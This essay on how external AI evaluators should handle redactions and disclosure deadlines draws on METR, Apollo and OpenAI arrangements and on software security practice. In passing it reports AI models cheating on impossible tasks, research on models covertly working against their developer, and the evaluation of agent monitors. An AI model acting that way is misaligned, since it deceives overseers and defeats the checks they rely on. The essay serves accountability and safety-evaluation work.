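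The arrangement looked very different by November. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from a METR investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, apparently the review that METR published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in research probably explained most of the acceleration.

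METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic could redact anything it liked, and METR could disclose how much access it had, that there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Readers could still see that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages of computing power, data or ideas that might slow progress. METR said it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months. It also said its understanding of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a careful reader would particularly want to see that information.

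METR had looked at the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods, its use of computing power, and records that credited progress to particular employees. This information would be very valuable to a competitor, and some of it was personal.

The redactions in this case removed much of the support for the report's alarming conclusion but not the conclusion itself, although people tend to suspect companies of redacting reports to hide bad news. This gives an easy excuse to anyone who would rather not believe METR. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. If so, the hidden evidence bears on what that policy requires of Anthropic, and outsiders have to take METR's word for what it contains.

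The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a company that showed its evaluators nothing would have nothing to redact. Counting redactions would make the May review look like the most open of these and the November one the least, which would be unfair to Anthropic. Its February risk report, which METR reviewed in May, had no redactions for METR to assess, but METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. Anthropic had summarised results from that evidence and left out the underlying material, and METR did not examine whether this was right. In November Anthropic had opened far more of its records, so it had far more to remove.

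The November report still fits the principle that Anthropic's chief executive set out in September, because METR published its key findings. But the principle doesn't cover the evidence behind those findings. Anthropic does not seem to have published detailed redaction terms for the evaluators who work inside the company.

### What a redaction statement tells the reader

The evaluator can make up for some of the missing evidence with a redaction statement. One for the invented chatbot might look like this:

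> At the developer's request, we removed three things from this report. We agree that the exact wording of our requests is dangerous and that the filter's design is a trade secret. Removing them does not affect our count of 18 failures in 60 trials. We do not agree that the number of test questions in the training data is confidential. Our conclusion that the advertised score is unreliable depends mainly on that number, and readers cannot check the conclusion without it. The developer also declined to show us the results of its own tests in July.

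A reader of this statement can rely on the 18 failures as much as before but should treat the criticism of the advertised score more cautiously. She also learns which side wanted the secrecy. The statement's last sentence isn't strictly about redaction, since it concerns a document that the evaluator never had, but it still helps a reader who wants to know what is missing.

Marking each redaction where it occurs helps, because a note at the end that "we removed some details" would leave readers unsure which paragraphs were affected. Anthropic marked each redaction this way in its 2025 report, and METR confirmed that it had, which gave the public some assurance that the rest of the text was unaffected.

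Readers can learn from a redaction statement that a conclusion depends on secret evidence, but they still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of that evidence. The evaluator may have misread it, or the evidence itself may be wrong. METR, for example, said it could not directly verify the effective compute estimates that Anthropic had shared with it.

The company's private explanations are a particular problem because they can lead a reviewer to withdraw a criticism for reasons readers can't see. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR originally complained that Anthropic hadn't analysed why the model was less likely than earlier ones to refuse work on AI safety research. Anthropic told METR something about the cause, and METR withdrew the complaint without saying what the cause was. METR withdrew another complaint after Anthropic told it that the model generally does write out its reasoning when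 it cheats on certain impossible tasks. Readers can judge whether that answer resolves the complaint, because METR published it. METR at least labelled both complaints as resolved by private correspondence instead of deleting them.

The statement "No redaction affected our conclusions" can be true and still mislead. Suppose an evaluator has three reasons to call a safeguard weak, each sufficient on its own, and the company removes all three from the public report. No single removal changes the conclusion, because the other two reasons would have supported it, but the reader now has no reason to believe it. The evaluator should therefore say what a reader could conclude from the public text alone.

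The company may also read the redaction statement before publication. If the contract lets the company cut that statement, readers can't infer from its absence that nothing was removed. The evaluator needs a separate right to say that something is missing and how much it matters, without the company editing what it says.

### OpenAI's agreements in 2026

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. Both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The evaluators limited their public report to a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information. According to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose those redactions, although they had been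 able to in some earlier evaluations.

Some secrecy is understandable, because a detailed report on a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to avoid it. That justifies removing the details, but a statement such as "OpenAI removed two passages about security" would not help an attacker much. METR and Redwood did disclose that they had accepted the restriction, and they said they expected greater transparency in future. Readers of the October summary are at least aware that they don't know what is missing.

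OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and their terms differ a lot. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Mowshowitz writes that Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public. Outsiders have no other way of learning about those models.

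Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's announcement, as ITPro and Mowshowitz quote it, gives much more detail about what METR and Goodfire may examine than about what they may publish.

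| Arrangement | Who may redact, and on what grounds | May the evaluator say so? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2025 | Anthropic, to protect confidential information; an informal understanding set this limit | METR did, and reported no changes |
| METR's reviews for Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Anthropic, mainly to protect sensitive information; it could also veto the whole review | Yes |
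| METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic, apparently on any grounds | Yes, including whether findings depended on what it removed |
| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood's embedded pilot at OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI, to protect sensitive information; the public got only a broad summary | Not independently |
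| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | No public results about internal-only models; otherwise unclear | Unclear |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

### How Apollo's terms work

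Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, each with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

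The word "request" suggests that Apollo could refuse. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI will be able to limit which supporting evidence becomes public. If Infobae is right, Apollo controls its conclusions, but OpenAI can keep much of the evidence for them from being published.

The rule about unfavourable findings limits the reasons OpenAI can give for asking for a removal, but an unfavourable finding can also be confidential. If the proof that training rewarded deception is in a confidential training record, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove it on those grounds, and it would be very hard to show that the true motive was embarrassment.

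One fair test is whether OpenAI would have wanted the same passage removed if the result had been good. A company that puts a flattering figure in its launch announcement can't very plausibly call a later, unflattering figure of the same kind a trade secret. Apollo could apply this test by checking what OpenAI has published about earlier models.

A separate rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that her team switched off a safety check during a training run, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It can look for independent proof, such as a record of the change, or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, a statement from the company that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

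This has some merit, because the engineer may be wrong or may be repeating a rumour about another team. OpenAI also can't easily dismiss a fact later if it has already attested to it.

Some of the most useful things an employee can tell an evaluator leave no record, such as that a manager discouraged people from looking into a problem. A reporter who heard this would look for a second source and would not normally need the company to confirm it. Apollo, however, could publish it only if OpenAI attested to its own bad conduct. Otherwise, Apollo could tell its readers little more than that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

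OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae adds that Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI. If only five people knew about the safety check and Apollo had spoken to one of them, a request for an attestation would come close to identifying that person. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking for several attestations at once, or asking only about facts that more than one person had mentioned.

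OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo in the first place, for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but again not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo's promise to list the questions it couldn't assess is therefore as important as its right to describe redactions.

### Objections, and what the evaluators say

Critics attacked the November agreements within a day. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what it covers, or let the company set different terms for each evaluator. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which readers should bear in mind.)

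Goodfire and Apollo can reasonably have different terms because they do different jobs, but the differences make the reports hard to compare. If Apollo describes its redactions and Transluce describes none, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing from Transluce's report or Transluce had no right to disclose the removals.

Three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, and whom OpenAI had recently fired, also criticised the agreements. Mowshowitz summarises their view as being that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why these conversations were happening when the chief executive had already promised employee-like access.

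The three former employees may have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know how it handles outsiders. OpenAI ostensibly fired them for some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz points to a possible chilling effect, whether or not the dismissals were justified. An engineer who saw three colleagues fired may tell Apollo as little as possible, and a right to publish would not give Apollo the information she withheld.

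The evaluators don't claim that the terms are ideal. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step toward broader rights of access and disclosure, according to UA.News. METR argued in 2025 that a publication review was a "reasonable expectation" given how sensitive Anthropic's information was. They argue, roughly, that limited terms now will produce useful findings and make it easier to ask for better terms later. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, partly agrees. He called the METR project extremely narrow but thought the collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

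The record so far only moderately supports this hope. METR could report redactions at Anthropic in March and May 2026, but that summer it accepted a pilot at OpenAI under which it could not report them. In November Apollo obtained the right to explain the effect of redactions, while Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from another report. What evaluators are allowed to see has grown faster than what they can show the public.

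Perhaps some people should see the removed evidence even if the public can't. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants legislators to read METR's full report. This would let someone outside the company check whether the evidence supports the conclusion without revealing that evidence to competitors. But legislators and their staff can leak it, and a subpoena is a slow way to settle whether one paragraph is a trade secret.

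### Sending disputes to an arbitrator

An evaluator and a developer could agree in their contract to send disputed redactions to an arbitrator whom both have chosen in advance. The arbitrator would read the passage, hear the arguments and decide whether it stays.

In the invented case, the evaluator wants to publish that 140 of the 200 test questions were in the training data, and the developer says this is a trade secret. The arbitrator would check the passage against the contract's definition of confidential information. She would then ask what a rival could do with it, and whether another wording would tell readers nearly as much. She would probably keep the number and remove the names of the data sources. If the definition were as broad as "all non-public information", she would have to side with the developer every time, so arbitration is only useful if the definition is narrow.

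The arbitrator would need to understand AI training well enough to recognise a real secret, and she couldn't work for a rival or depend on the developer for income. Few people meet both conditions. A retired judge with a technical adviser could perhaps fill the role, or an official from a government testing institute. The developer would also take part in many more disputes than any single evaluator, so it should not be able to drop an arbitrator who has ruled against it.

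Disputes over redactions can delay publication. The Iraq Inquiry's argument with the British government over what it could publish held up its warning letters for a year. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing the rest of its report on time and marking where the disputed passage would go. The passage should stay out until the arbitrator decides, because disclosure can't be undone. If she rules for the evaluator, it can then add the passage. She would need a short deadline, perhaps ten working days, since few readers will return six months later for one paragraph.

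A developer might well refuse to let an outsider publish something it believes is worth billions. In that case, the arbitrator could give an opinion instead of a binding decision. The developer could still remove the passage, but the evaluator could report that the arbitrator had found no good reason for removing it, which would be embarrassing enough to discourage weak claims. For dangerous information, the arbitrator should consult a relevant expert, and a passage should stay out if real doubt remains about whether it is safe to publish, because the people it might harm have no say in the contract.

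Arbitration can't help with documents that the developer never showed the evaluator. It also depends on the evaluator being willing to start a dispute with a company it relies on for access. The contract could instead require the arbitrator to review every redaction that removes evidence for a main conclusion, whether or not the evaluator complains.

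## Time to fix a problem before it becomes public

Most redactions are permanent, but some information is dangerous only until the company fixes the flaw it reveals. For example, the wording that got past the invented chatbot's safeguard does much less harm once the developer can block those requests, so the evaluator could withhold it until then and publish it afterwards.

Coordinated disclosure is the software security practice of giving a company private notice of a problem and a deadline to fix it before publication. The company accepts the finding, and the delay protects the people who use its product. A company uses an accuracy check, by contrast, to say that a finding may be wrong. A developer that disputes the 18 failures needs an answer to its objection, which a three-month delay in publication won't provide.

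The delay also covers only information an attacker could use. If the report states that the developer misled customers about how reliably its chatbot refuses harmful requests, publishing that finding puts nobody in more danger, so an unfinished repair is no reason to withhold it.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, applies this logic strictly. According to an FAQ that it has since updated (Google Project Zero, 2019), when a company calls a reported flaw invalid or declines to fix it, the team publishes the technical details and an assessment of the company's response, since there is no repair to wait for. Project Zero thinks this has made companies more careful about which reports they dismiss.

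### How long security researchers wait

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws to the companies responsible. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. In its advice to companies, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, so a company can't gain time by ignoring the email.

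Google Project Zero gives a company 90 days to fix a problem. If the company releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. For example, if the company releases a fix on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero normally publishes the details that day. Its *90+30 policy* and CERT/CC's rules also provide for several special cases.

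| Situation | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | Publishes on day 45, fixed or not | Publishes 30 days after a fix, or on day 90 if there is none |
| Fix will be slightly late | Will negotiate the date | May allow 14 more days, then publishes on day 120 |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Likely to publish sooner | Allows 7 days, with up to 3 more on similar terms |
| Repair is unusually hard | Will publish later | Has rarely extended the deadline |

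CERT/CC admits that 45 days can be tough for a large organisation but says that a shorter period would not realistically help. It argues for publishing even without a fix because, in its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they have to publish everything themselves to force the company to act. It also publishes the company's own statement, even when the company disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment.

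Before adopting deadlines, Project Zero's researchers let companies decide when a flaw became public. They did this for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero uses the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for that older practice, although most people would apply it to a system with deadlines too.

The team has since extended a deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in several manufacturers' processors.

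Since July 2025, Project Zero has published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the company and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), announcing the change, describes the notice as an alert, not a blueprint for attackers, because the team withholds all technical details.

The notice is mainly for companies that build on other companies' software. A chip maker may finish a fix and pass it to a phone maker, which may then take months to send it to users. If the phone maker knows a fix is coming, it can ask the chip maker for it. Willis also hopes outsiders will be able to track how long a fix takes to reach a user's device.

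That second hope has had limited success so far. Google Project Zero was still running the trial in November 2026, and its public tracker listed fix times for 57 flaws it had reported that year. For 46 of them, the column for the first user device known to have the fix was marked "Unknown".

An AI evaluator could publish a similar notice with little risk, such as "On 10 August we reported a weakness in a safeguard to this developer, and we will publish on 24 September." An attacker would learn very little from it, since people already assume that chatbot safeguards have weaknesses. The notice would also make it harder to drop the report quietly.

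### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

The best statistical evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which combined records of software flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to study how long companies took to release a fix. In its hazard model, public disclosure made a company that had not yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

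If a company has a 1% chance of finishing a repair on any given day, the repair will take 100 days on average. If publication raises that chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days. Real repairs don't have a constant daily chance of finishing, so this example only gives a sense of the size of the effect.

Arora and colleagues also found that companies fixed severe flaws faster, and that open-source projects were faster than companies that keep their code private. Their results were consistent with a second public dataset.

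The evidence is old, however. Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted the study's data, dates it to 2001–2003, when few companies had a routine for handling such reports. Researchers also didn't choose at random which flaws to publish. A researcher may publish a flaw that seems minor at once but report a frightening one privately, and a company would treat the two differently even if both stayed private. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but probably not for everything the researcher knew when deciding.

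More importantly, the study measures the effect of publication, while a deadline is meant to make the company act earlier because it expects publication. A company that hurries to fix a flaw after it becomes public would probably also hurry to fix one before that happens, but this is an inference.

According to Project Zero's own figures up to July 2025, of the flaws it reported under a 90-day deadline, companies fixed 95.5% before it published them. Since February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period, the figure has been 96.9%.

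Those percentages count fixes in the grace period as on time. Of the 1,927 flaws since February 2015, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days, 238 in the grace period, and 60 too late or not at all. Subtracting these from the lifetime totals leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which 35 missed the deadline. The share of flaws not fixed within 90 days therefore fell only from 17% before the change to 15% afterwards, and most of the apparent improvement came from the two-week grace period.

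The high success rate therefore shows that companies can usually meet a 90-day deadline. It doesn't show how long they would have taken without one, because Project Zero has no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline.

The trend in average repair times has the same limitation. Schoen (2022) reports that companies took an average of 67 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2019, 54 days for those reported in 2020 and 52 for 2021. The 90-day deadline applied in all three years, so its introduction can't explain the decline. The combined average for Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux fell only from about 68 days to about 59. The rest of the drop came from a mixed group of other companies and projects, and Schoen warns that the researchers may have examined different ones from year to year.

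Project Zero's before-and-after anecdotes are more relevant. One company responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and another reacted to the policy by releasing security updates twice as often. These are encouraging, but the team chose which examples to mention and doesn't name the companies.

Some of the speed may also come from delaying other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have prioritized its reports over those that arrived without a deadline. If an engineer sets aside one dangerous flaw to fix another by its deadline, the published average repair time improves, but users may be no safer. Project Zero argues that more researchers should set deadlines, so that companies hire enough people to meet them all.

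The tracker from November 2026 suggests that companies still usually fix flaws in time. Half of the 57 fixes took 42 days or less, 54 took no more than 90 days, and the slowest took 101. Six other flaws had passed their deadline without a fix. Five of the six were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and three of these dated from March. Google's team evidently doesn't give the company special treatment, but the threat of publication doesn't always get Google to fix flaws in time.

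### An early audit of facial analysis

AI researchers borrowed some of these methods several years ago. The 2018 Gender Shades study tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made far more mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers followed a structured disclosure procedure, sharing their results privately with the companies before naming the companies in public.

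In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit to see what had changed (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Raji and Buolamwini ran these on the same photographs and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

| | IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (audited) | Amazon (not audited) | Kairos (not audited) |
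|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | Fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points | 8.66% in August 2018 | 6.60% in August 2018 |
| Error on darker-skinned women | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points | 31.37% in August 2018 | 22.50% in August 2018 |

By then, the audited companies were performing much better overall than Amazon and Kairos. A fall of 17.7 points or more in a few months is large, and it's hard to believe the audit had nothing to do with it, since the greatest improvement was for the group the audit had singled out.

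But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they might have been improving at the same rate from a worse start. The second round also reused the photographs from the first. A company familiar with them could have improved its score more than its product, though the results don't show that any company did this.

The study can't isolate the effect of early notice, because the audited companies got private notice, public naming and bad press together, while Amazon and Kairos got none of these. The paper's title credits the naming. If the researchers had published without warning anyone, the companies might have fixed their products just as quickly. To test early notice, researchers would have to warn a random selection of the companies, publicly name all of them on the same day, and compare how long each took to fix its product.

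### When waiting does less harm

Without that kind of evidence, an evaluator has to estimate whether waiting will protect people. In a simple model, the answer depends on four quantities. Let *u* be the harm per day while the flaw is secret, and *d* the harm per day once it is public but unfixed. Let the repair take *F* days if the developer works in secret, and *f* days if it works in public.

If the evaluator waits for the repair, the total harm is *uF*. If it publishes at once, the total is *df*. Waiting is better when

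*uF* < *df*.

Suppose *u* is 1 unit of harm a day, *d* is 5 and *f* is 20 days. Publishing at once then causes 100 units of harm. Waiting is better if the secret repair takes 60 days, because it causes only 60 units. If the repair takes 120 days, waiting causes 120 units, and the evaluator should have published on the first day, even though the problem does five times as much harm each day once it is public.

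*u* may not be close to zero, because people other than the evaluator and the developer may know about the problem. Project Zero takes this view of software, since attackers regularly find the same flaws as its own researchers. Flaws in a popular chatbot seem even more likely to be found by others, because anyone with an account can try a hundred ways of asking for something dangerous, while finding a flaw in a phone's operating system takes rare skill. People who oppose publishing unfixed flaws tend to assume that only the evaluator and the developer know about them, in which case *u* would be close to zero and waiting would always be better.

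If attackers are already using the flaw, *u* may be as high as 4. Waiting then beats publication only if the repair takes less than 25 days, which is why deadlines in such cases are much shorter.

The model also helps interpret the estimate by Arora and colleagues. If publication makes a company two and a half times as likely to finish the fix on any given day, *F* is roughly two and a half times *f*. Waiting for the fix is then better only if publication would multiply the daily harm by more than two and a half.

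Whether publishing a finding before the problem is fixed would help attackers depends largely on what the evaluator publishes. Project Zero argues that its reports on unfixed flaws give attackers little help, because an attacker usually needs several flaws together and a lot of extra work to make them reliable. That argument also applies to the bare statement that a chatbot's safeguard failed in 18 of 60 trials, but not to the exact wording that defeats the safeguard, which anyone can paste into the chatbot and use within a minute.

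An evaluator that removes the wording may therefore reduce *d* from 5 to, say, 1.5. Publishing at once would then cause 30 units of harm, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the repair took less than 30 days. For some readers *d* could even be lower than *u*, because a school that learns about the failure can stop using the chatbot until the developer fixes it.

### Why set the date in advance

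In practice, the evaluator doesn't know how long the repair will take. The developer knows more, but it has an interest in asking for plenty of time, and its engineers may make honest mistakes in their estimates.

Suppose that nine in ten repairs take 60 days and the tenth takes 600, with the other numbers as before. An evaluator that always waits for the fix causes an average of 114 units of harm (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 600), compared with 100 for one that always publishes immediately.

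A third evaluator waits for the fix but publishes after 100 days if there isn't one. In nine cases out of ten, the harm is 60 units. In the tenth, it is 200 units, with 100 during the wait and 100 after publication. The average is 74, which is better than under either of the simpler policies. The deadline keeps most of the benefit of waiting and limits the harm when a fix takes unusually long.

| Time the secret repair would take | Publish at once | Wait for the fix | Wait up to 100 days |
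|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 days | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| 600 days | 100 | 600 | 200 |
| Never finished | 100 | No limit | 200 |

In this example, waiting 100 days (*df*/*u*) does as much harm as publishing immediately. Setting the deadline there keeps the total harm to at most double what it would have been if the evaluator had known the repair time. If the repair takes less than 100 days, waiting is the best choice. If it takes longer, the total harm is 200 units, whereas immediate publication would have caused 100. The numbers are invented, so the similarity to Project Zero's 90 days is a coincidence.

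In the 120-day row, the deadline does worse than both alternatives because the evaluator waits 100 days and then publishes when the developer is only 20 days from finishing. Part of the problem is the assumption that the developer's earlier work doesn't speed up the fix after publication. If the developer could finish within five days of publication, the total would be 125. But a fixed deadline can still force publication shortly before a fix is ready, which is why CERT/CC and Project Zero both allow some flexibility near the end.

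It can also lead an evaluator that redoes the calculation each time to never publish, even though each decision looks sensible. If the developer says on day 100 that it needs only 20 more days, the waiting rule counts 20 units against waiting and 100 against publishing, so the evaluator should agree. If the developer says the same thing on day 120, the calculation gives the same answer.

A fixed date prevents this if the evaluator enforces it. Project Zero grants its 14-day grace period only if the company commits to releasing the fix within that time, and it doesn't grant a second one. Before agreeing to extra time, an AI evaluator could also ask for evidence, such as a version of the repaired safeguard that it can test.

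The table also leaves out the main reason to set a deadline, which is that it can speed up the repair. A developer that would have taken 120 days at its own pace might finish in 85 if it knows the finding will be published on day 100. The harm is then 85 units, less than from publishing at once or from waiting without a deadline. The evaluator gets this benefit only if it tells the developer the date at the beginning. A secret deadline still limits the harm from a very slow repair, but it can't make the developer work faster.

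### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

Disclosure deadlines for software flaws are based on the assumption that one company can write a fix and that releasing it will solve the problem. For AI flaws, at least one part of that assumption is often false.

A jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, may work on chatbots from several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) cites such transferable flaws as a reason for better reporting. It recommends standard report forms, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. Without that infrastructure, an evaluator that tests one chatbot may warn only its developer and leave the others exposed.

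The more developers a problem affects, the less likely they are all to fix it in time. If five companies each have an independent 85% chance of finishing within 90 days, all five will finish on time only 44% of the time. An evaluator that waited for the last company would usually wait too long, while publishing when the first was ready would expose the customers of the other four. A single publication date for all five is cruder but easier to defend, and it stops any one developer from holding up the rest.

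Security organisations disagree about how widely to share a flaw before it becomes public. CERT/CC will generally tell anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including companies whose products are not affected. Project Zero by default tells only the company or project that has to write the fix. It has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. For a jailbreak, the evaluator could avoid some of these problems by testing the main chatbots itself and telling only the developers whose products fail.

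A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely by changing a few lines of code, but a developer that retrains its chatbot or adds a filter may only reduce the failure rate, say from 30% to 5%, without being able to explain the remaining failures. Whether that counts as a fix is a matter of opinion, and the developer and the outside researchers will disagree if they leave the question until the deadline.

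They should agree at the start on a test that uses new requests of the same kind, since the developer has already seen the original 60. Even a perfect result needs careful wording, because if the chatbot refuses all 60 new requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%.

If a complete repair is impossible, *F* is infinite and waiting for one makes no sense. The evaluator should publish its findings on the agreed date, including the failure rates before and after the attempted repair. Customers can then decide whether 5% is acceptable for their purpose.

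A flaw that a developer has fixed in its chatbot may return in a new version, because training can affect many behaviours at once. A claim that the flaw is fixed therefore applies only to a particular version, and the evaluator should repeat the test on later ones.

If the flaw returns in the next version, the developer has a weaker claim to another full repair period, because it already had the test and could have run it before release. The delay should also be shorter under the waiting rule. Attackers have learned from the first report that this safeguard is worth trying, so each day of secrecy now does more harm.

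AI developers that run their models on their own computers have one advantage over software companies in delivering fixes. Schoen looked at how long the makers of three web browsers took to repair flaws that Project Zero had reported. For Chrome and WebKit, most of the delay came after developers had written the fix. Chrome's developers took 5.3 days on average to write a public fix and another 24.6 to release it to users. For WebKit, which Apple's Safari uses, the figures were 11.6 and 61.1 days.

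The developer of a hosted chatbot can switch everyone to a new filter on the same day. It still has to test the filter, since one that blocks too much could make the chatbot useless to a chemistry teacher, but it doesn't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for customers to install a fix. If people can download the model, the developer can release a safer version but can't make anybody delete the old one, and some people will keep it because it is less safe. No waiting period would then be long enough, so the evaluator has to decide whether to publish the dangerous details at all.

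For the hosted chatbot in the invented case, 45 days seems a reasonable starting point. CERT/CC's experience suggests that large organisations can meet that deadline with some effort, and the developer doesn't have to wait for customers to update. But no study has tested the figure for AI safeguards, and a fix that requires retraining the whole model could take longer.

The evaluator might then write to the developer on 10 August with the results and a way to reproduce them, and say that it will publish on 24 September. Within a week it would announce that it had reported a weakness, without describing the weakness. If the developer had a new filter ready by 15 September, the evaluator would test it with 60 fresh requests and add the result to the report. If the developer had nothing ready by the 24th, the evaluator would publish the failure rate anyway but leave out the wording of the requests.

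## How advance notice can be misused, and when to withhold it

An evaluator that notifies a developer 45 days before publishing gives the developer time to repair a safeguard. The developer can also use that time to publish its own account first, call its lawyers or pressure anyone who talked to the evaluator. Companies have done all of these things after learning about damaging findings before the public did.

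### Publishing first

In March 2018 Facebook knew that The New York Times and the Observer, a British newspaper, were about to publish stories about Cambridge Analytica. The political data firm had obtained information on 50 million Facebook users without their permission. On Friday evening, the day before the stories were due, Facebook announced that it was suspending the firm.

The announcement gave the impression that Facebook had looked into the matter, but a person with knowledge of it told Bloomberg that the company was acting on what the reporters had told it and had not verified their information (*How Facebook Made Its Cambridge Analytica Data Crisis Even Worse*, 2018). Gabriel Dance, one of the reporters, complained that Facebook had "burned us", according to Nieman Lab.

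Bloomberg thought the move backfired because the suspension made the newspapers' story look more credible. That is a journalist's judgement about one very large story. With a smaller story, most readers might see only the company's version, because it came out first.

Receiving questions from an evaluator doesn't oblige a developer to keep quiet until the report is published. An evaluator with a contract can get the developer to agree to an embargo. An evaluator without one can finish its report before sending the questions, and warn the developer that it will publish immediately if the developer makes the subject public first.

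A developer can be justified in publishing a finding early if customers are at risk, since they are better off hearing about it even a day sooner. But the developer should say who found the problem, and it shouldn't describe an outsider's finding as the result of its own review.

A developer's claim to have fixed the problem is harder to deal with. The developer of the hypothetical chatbot, for example, may have blocked only the 60 requests that the evaluator sent. The second audit of facial analysis systems could not rule out such a narrow fix because it reused the first audit's photographs.

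The evaluator can guard against this by sending the developer only half of the requests. Suppose each half produced nine failures out of 30. After the repair, the evaluator reruns both halves and finds no failures in the shared half and nine in the half it kept. If the repair worked equally well on both, there would be only about a one in a thousand chance that all nine failures would be in the unshared half. The evaluator should use its first letter to ask for a few days with the new safeguard to run this test.

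### Legal threats and injunctions

Facebook had also sent the newspapers letters arguing that the data leak was not a "breach". The Observer's reporter, Carole Cadwalladr, wrote that Facebook had threatened to sue. The Times confirmed that it had received a letter but said it did not consider the letter a legal threat. Press Gazette counts four legal threats against the Observer over the story, three from Cambridge Analytica and one from Facebook.

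The Observer published anyway. A nonprofit with a dozen staff and no lawyer might not have, and nobody would have heard about it.

Facebook was entitled to dispute the word "breach", and a careful editor would want to know why it did. An evaluator that receives such a letter should consider the factual objection on its merits, separately from the company's threat over publication. It can also tell its readers about the threat.

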